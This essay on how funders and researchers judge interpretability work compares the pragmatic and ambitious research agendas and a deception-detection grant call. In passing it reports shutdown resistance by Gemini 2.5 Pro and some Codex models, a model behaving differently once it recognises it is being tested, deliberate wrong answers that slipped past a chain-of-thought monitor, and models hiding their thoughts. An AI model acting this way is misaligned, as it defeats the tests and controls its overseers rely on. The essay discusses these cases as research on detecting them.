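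They therefore also tried to explain existing dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers suggest training bridged models only on important behaviours such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does.

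## Should interpretability be judged by useful tasks?

A funder can judge interpretability research by how well it explains a network or by whether it helps with a practical task. Open Philanthropy used both standards in 2025. It starred the applications area and required applicants there and in activation monitoring to compare their methods with rival ones. It also kept areas for basic research, where applicants didn't yet have to show that a method was useful. In 2021, it had not asked interpretability applicants for such comparisons.

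### The aims of 2021

In late 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* asked for contributions to the "mechanistic understanding" of neural networks. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, wrote the detailed description, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*. He wanted researchers to translate a network's parameters into algorithms that people can read, so that auditors could catch problems nobody had thought to test for. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a looser account of the whole. He also wanted methods that didn't require researchers to assume what they would find, which would have ruled out most probes. The long-term goal was to fully understand one modern network, for example, well enough to write its weights by hand without consulting the original. Applicants had to explain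 how their project would reduce risk, but they didn't have to beat another method.

Paul Christiano (2021), in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, argued that understanding networks could be valuable long before it became a practical tool. With a reasonably complete account of how a network thinks, researchers could see if it was behaving well only because people were watching. This would give them a clear warning, even though they might not know how to fix the problem. Even partial understanding could help resolve disputes about how models generalise. Christiano expected that training a model not to show certain thoughts would teach it to hide them. He still thought interpretability would be incredibly useful, because it could provide a warning without being used in training.

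Christiano's concern was that researchers almost never understood even tiny pieces of a network well. He wasn't worried that their methods worked only on such pieces, because he thought they could probably automate the work later. To test their understanding, he wanted them to replace a piece with a handwritten algorithm and check that the network still performed as well. In one experiment on a vision network, switching off a group of curve-detecting neurons reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and a handwritten replacement recovered half of the loss. Christiano wanted full recovery, since even a crude approximation might recover half. This test measures understanding numerically, but the replacement isn't useful in itself because the network already has a curve detector.

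### The case for measurable usefulness

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. They said they were disappointed by how little progress ambitious work had made, including their own. They now choose problems that they think matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals on future ones.

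Their main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for much of 2024. They judged new designs by how accurately the designs rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. The designs improved, but the researchers didn't know how much error was acceptable or what an autoencoder with less error would let them do. They learned far more from tasks. For instance, they had predicted that autoencoder probes would generalise better, but the probes did poorly. They concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal, but that researchers who already know what to look for are better off building a dataset for it.

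Their example of a useful result comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model was recognising the tests and behaving accordingly. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering vector. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also used this case to argue for tying research to concrete goals. The 8% figure is uncertain because the vector itself might have contained some misaligned concepts. Nanda's team thinks this unlikely but says researchers should check for it.

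The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't use the model's internals. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

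Nanda and his colleagues acknowledge that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They therefore recommend regularly looking for ways the task and the real goal could diverge. Their idea of a task is also broader than the word "pragmatic" suggests, and includes using an explanation of a phenomenon to predict the effect of an experiment. A correct prediction counts as success if the phenomenon matters for safety. Christiano's replacement test could qualify as a task on the same terms.

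One reader objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come from people who can say in advance how their work will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world before he invented it. The team replied that this might be true and that its own members disagree about how much undirected research to do. But they think many researchers already prefer such work, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good on a practical problem. They suggest that researchers review a new line of work after about two weeks and continue only if they deliberately choose to.

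### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who co-wrote OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion rather than his team's. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides only a little information, which may be misleading, while opening a proper debugger may show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks fully understanding networks would help most where different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming.

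Gao also argues that developers can better judge which changes in future models would break a safety method if they know why it works. If they know only that it has worked so far, they may get no warning before it stops working. He says that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

He also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. One test replaces a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation and checks whether the model still performs as well. A test for circuits, called causal scrubbing, swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A researcher who adopts a stricter test will probably have a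 less impressive result to publish, so Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares explanations of two tasks of roughly similar difficulty. The 2022 circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and did not explain the network's other layers. His team's sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, as he acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be interpretable, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. Under the 2021 call, a specially built model would have counted as a milestone only if it performed as well as an ordinary model and was as easy to train. Sparse models need far too much computing power to meet that condition.

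A reader of Gao's post questioned whether full understanding is possible, because being certain of even one answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change that answer. The reader added that if the goal is only to make answers more reliable, it's unclear how this approach differs from pragmatic interpretability. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

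### The case that the returns are too small

Seven months before these two posts, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should assume the ambitious project will fail. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour in about a paragraph. If that were possible, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

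Nobody needs a whole model to fit into one paragraph, however. Programmers can maintain software too large to remember because they can read the part that matters for a given question. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument when they point out that the unusual cases a short explanation leaves out are often the dangerous ones. Nanda's team suspects that networks contain some clear structure along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and is willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects. The proofs of Gross and colleagues showed that setting such limits can be difficult even for a tiny network.

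Hendrycks and Hiscott also review interpretability's track record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, but in a 2020 study they barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. A pattern that seemed to explain a neuron in the language model BERT disappeared on a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components responsible for one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The saliency map result closely resembles what Heap and colleagues later found for the explanation scores of autoencoder units, so the field is still repeating some of its mistakes.

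The two writers conclude from this record that the returns are "roughly nonexistent" and recommend fewer resources, though not an end to the research. Christopher Potts of Stanford disagrees in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He writes that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another kind of language model, and that a method for inspecting image classifiers helped its inventors build one of the best classifiers as early as 2013. These examples counter the claim that interpretability has produced nothing, but they mostly concern better performance and don't show that it has made any model safer.

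Hendrycks and Hiscott still support some work on a model's internals. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty and then reads or changes them. The approach includes much of what the 2025 call means by probing and steering. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in it, but his recommendation is close to what Nanda's team later chose to do.

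### Do today's tasks predict tomorrow's usefulness?

Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon. Gao thinks AGI will probably look very different. If he is right, a method's score on a task today may be a poor predictor of whether the method will work when it matters most.

A method can succeed at a useful task on one model and fail on its successor, as chain-of-thought monitoring has. Nanda's team lists reading the chain of thought among the simple methods to try first, and it worked well when they wrote their post. But in OpenAI's tests, a monitor that had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers missed most of GPT-6 Astra's.

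This supports Gao's warning that such methods can stop working. But OpenAI discovered the change by repeating a task-based test, and nobody can yet explain a frontier model fully enough to have predicted it. The result is a reason to repeat tests on every new model and to treat a good score as temporary. It doesn't show that ambitious interpretability would have lasted longer, because there was no ambitious method to compare.

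### Should a young method have to win?

Prompting benefits from everything companies spend on training models to follow instructions, while a new white-box method may be the work of a few people over several months. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related complaint, that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods avoid, so research survives if it beats those methods, whether or not it improves understanding. Nanda's team is less sympathetic and wants researchers to develop a new method only after the standard ones have fallen short on a task that matters, because it's easy to build a complicated method that does worse than a simple baseline.

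The history of autoencoder steering suggests that a poor early result can be misleading. Autoencoders did worse than prompting in AxBench, but much of the gap seems to have come from poor feature labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen improved without changing the autoencoders. A funder who had abandoned autoencoder steering after AxBench would have done so partly because of those labels.

Prompting still performed best after the repair, though, so anyone who had used the original comparison to choose a method would have chosen correctly. It makes sense to ask researchers to compare a new method with existing ones without requiring the new method to perform better. Open Philanthropy did this in 2025, and an applicant whose method lost the comparison could still have met every condition.

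### What a lost comparison counts against

Hendrycks and Hiscott use the failure of sparse autoencoders as evidence against mechanistic interpretability in general. They mention that autoencoders did worse than "a simple baseline" at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In the study by Smith and colleagues, that baseline was a linear probe on the same model's activations, so the better method was also a white-box one. Google now uses more elaborate probes of this kind to protect Gemini.

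The result counts against autoencoders as a basis for classifiers. It also gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for working with whole patterns of activation, since breaking the activations into small units made the classifier worse. But it isn't evidence that a model's internals are useless for safety, and it has little bearing on attempts to decompose the weights or train sparse networks, neither of which Smith and colleagues tested.

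A single comparison therefore counts mainly against one method on one task. A conclusion about the whole field would require many failures with different methods and a reason to think they share a cause. Hendrycks and Hiscott offer such a reason in their argument about complexity. Their evidence is strongest against the claim that each neuron or unit has a single simple role, because it failed in several of their examples. If probes on whole activations had also lost consistently, the case against white-box methods in general would be much stronger.

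Other researchers think the two sides can learn from each other. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), written partly in reply to Nanda and Gao, credits the pragmatic side with grounding research in real behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something important.

### What funders did next

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, opened a much narrower interpretability call than Open Philanthropy's. Schmidt Sciences asked for proposals for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years. Applications were due by 26 May. It described the programme as a pilot that could lead to a significantly larger investment if researchers made meaningful progress.

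Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. This covers outright falsehoods, misleading confidence, omitting relevant information and tampering with evidence. The definition excludes honest mistakes, which makes the task harder to set up. Suppose a model tells a customer that a watch is waterproof when it isn't. Researchers can check the watch, but they also need evidence that the model internally represented the claim as false, such as its answer to the same question in a neutral setting. If they label every false statement as deception, a detector may learn to recognise errors rather than deception.

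The funder wanted tools that outperform baselines that have no access to the weights, to show that knowledge of the internals helps. For steering, it was especially interested in methods that beat prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, much as Open Philanthropy had been. For detection, its wording is less demanding in one respect, because a probe could beat every monitor that has no access to the weights and still lose to the monitored model fine-tuned as a classifier, which was Open Philanthropy's preferred baseline when labels were plentiful.

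Schmidt Sciences excluded research on the training objectives of sparse autoencoders unless it also measured the effect on monitoring or steering. A project that only reduced reconstruction error would therefore be ineligible. Nanda's team had learned from its own work in 2024 that reducing this error was not enough. Schmidt Sciences also excluded forecasting how models generalise, general-purpose auditing and capability elicitation unless the project explicitly assessed deceptive behaviour. Open Philanthropy's rules, by contrast, allowed a researcher to apply to study superposition in a toy model without testing the work on any safety problem.

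Schmidt Sciences also invited negative results on steering, specifically evidence that black-box fine-tuning consistently beats every interpretability-inspired method. One such study would not settle the argument about the field, but a consistent pattern across many methods would be much better evidence than the individual failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott collected. It would also help developers, who could stop using the more complicated methods.

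Schmidt Sciences also ran a broader call, *Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI. Its deadline was nine days before the interpretability pilot's, and it offered two tiers of grants, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million. Schmidt Sciences planned to support some of the topics it had excluded from the pilot through this larger programme, so the exclusions don't mean that it considered all those topics worthless.

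Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call has no known successor. The organisation, now named Coefficient Giving, has since invited proposals for AI governance work, including research and training programmes, with a deadline of 25 January 2026. It may return to technical research. The MATS description of its fellowship with Jake Mendel lists writing "a section of a future RFP" as a possible task, but does not specify the RFP's subjects.
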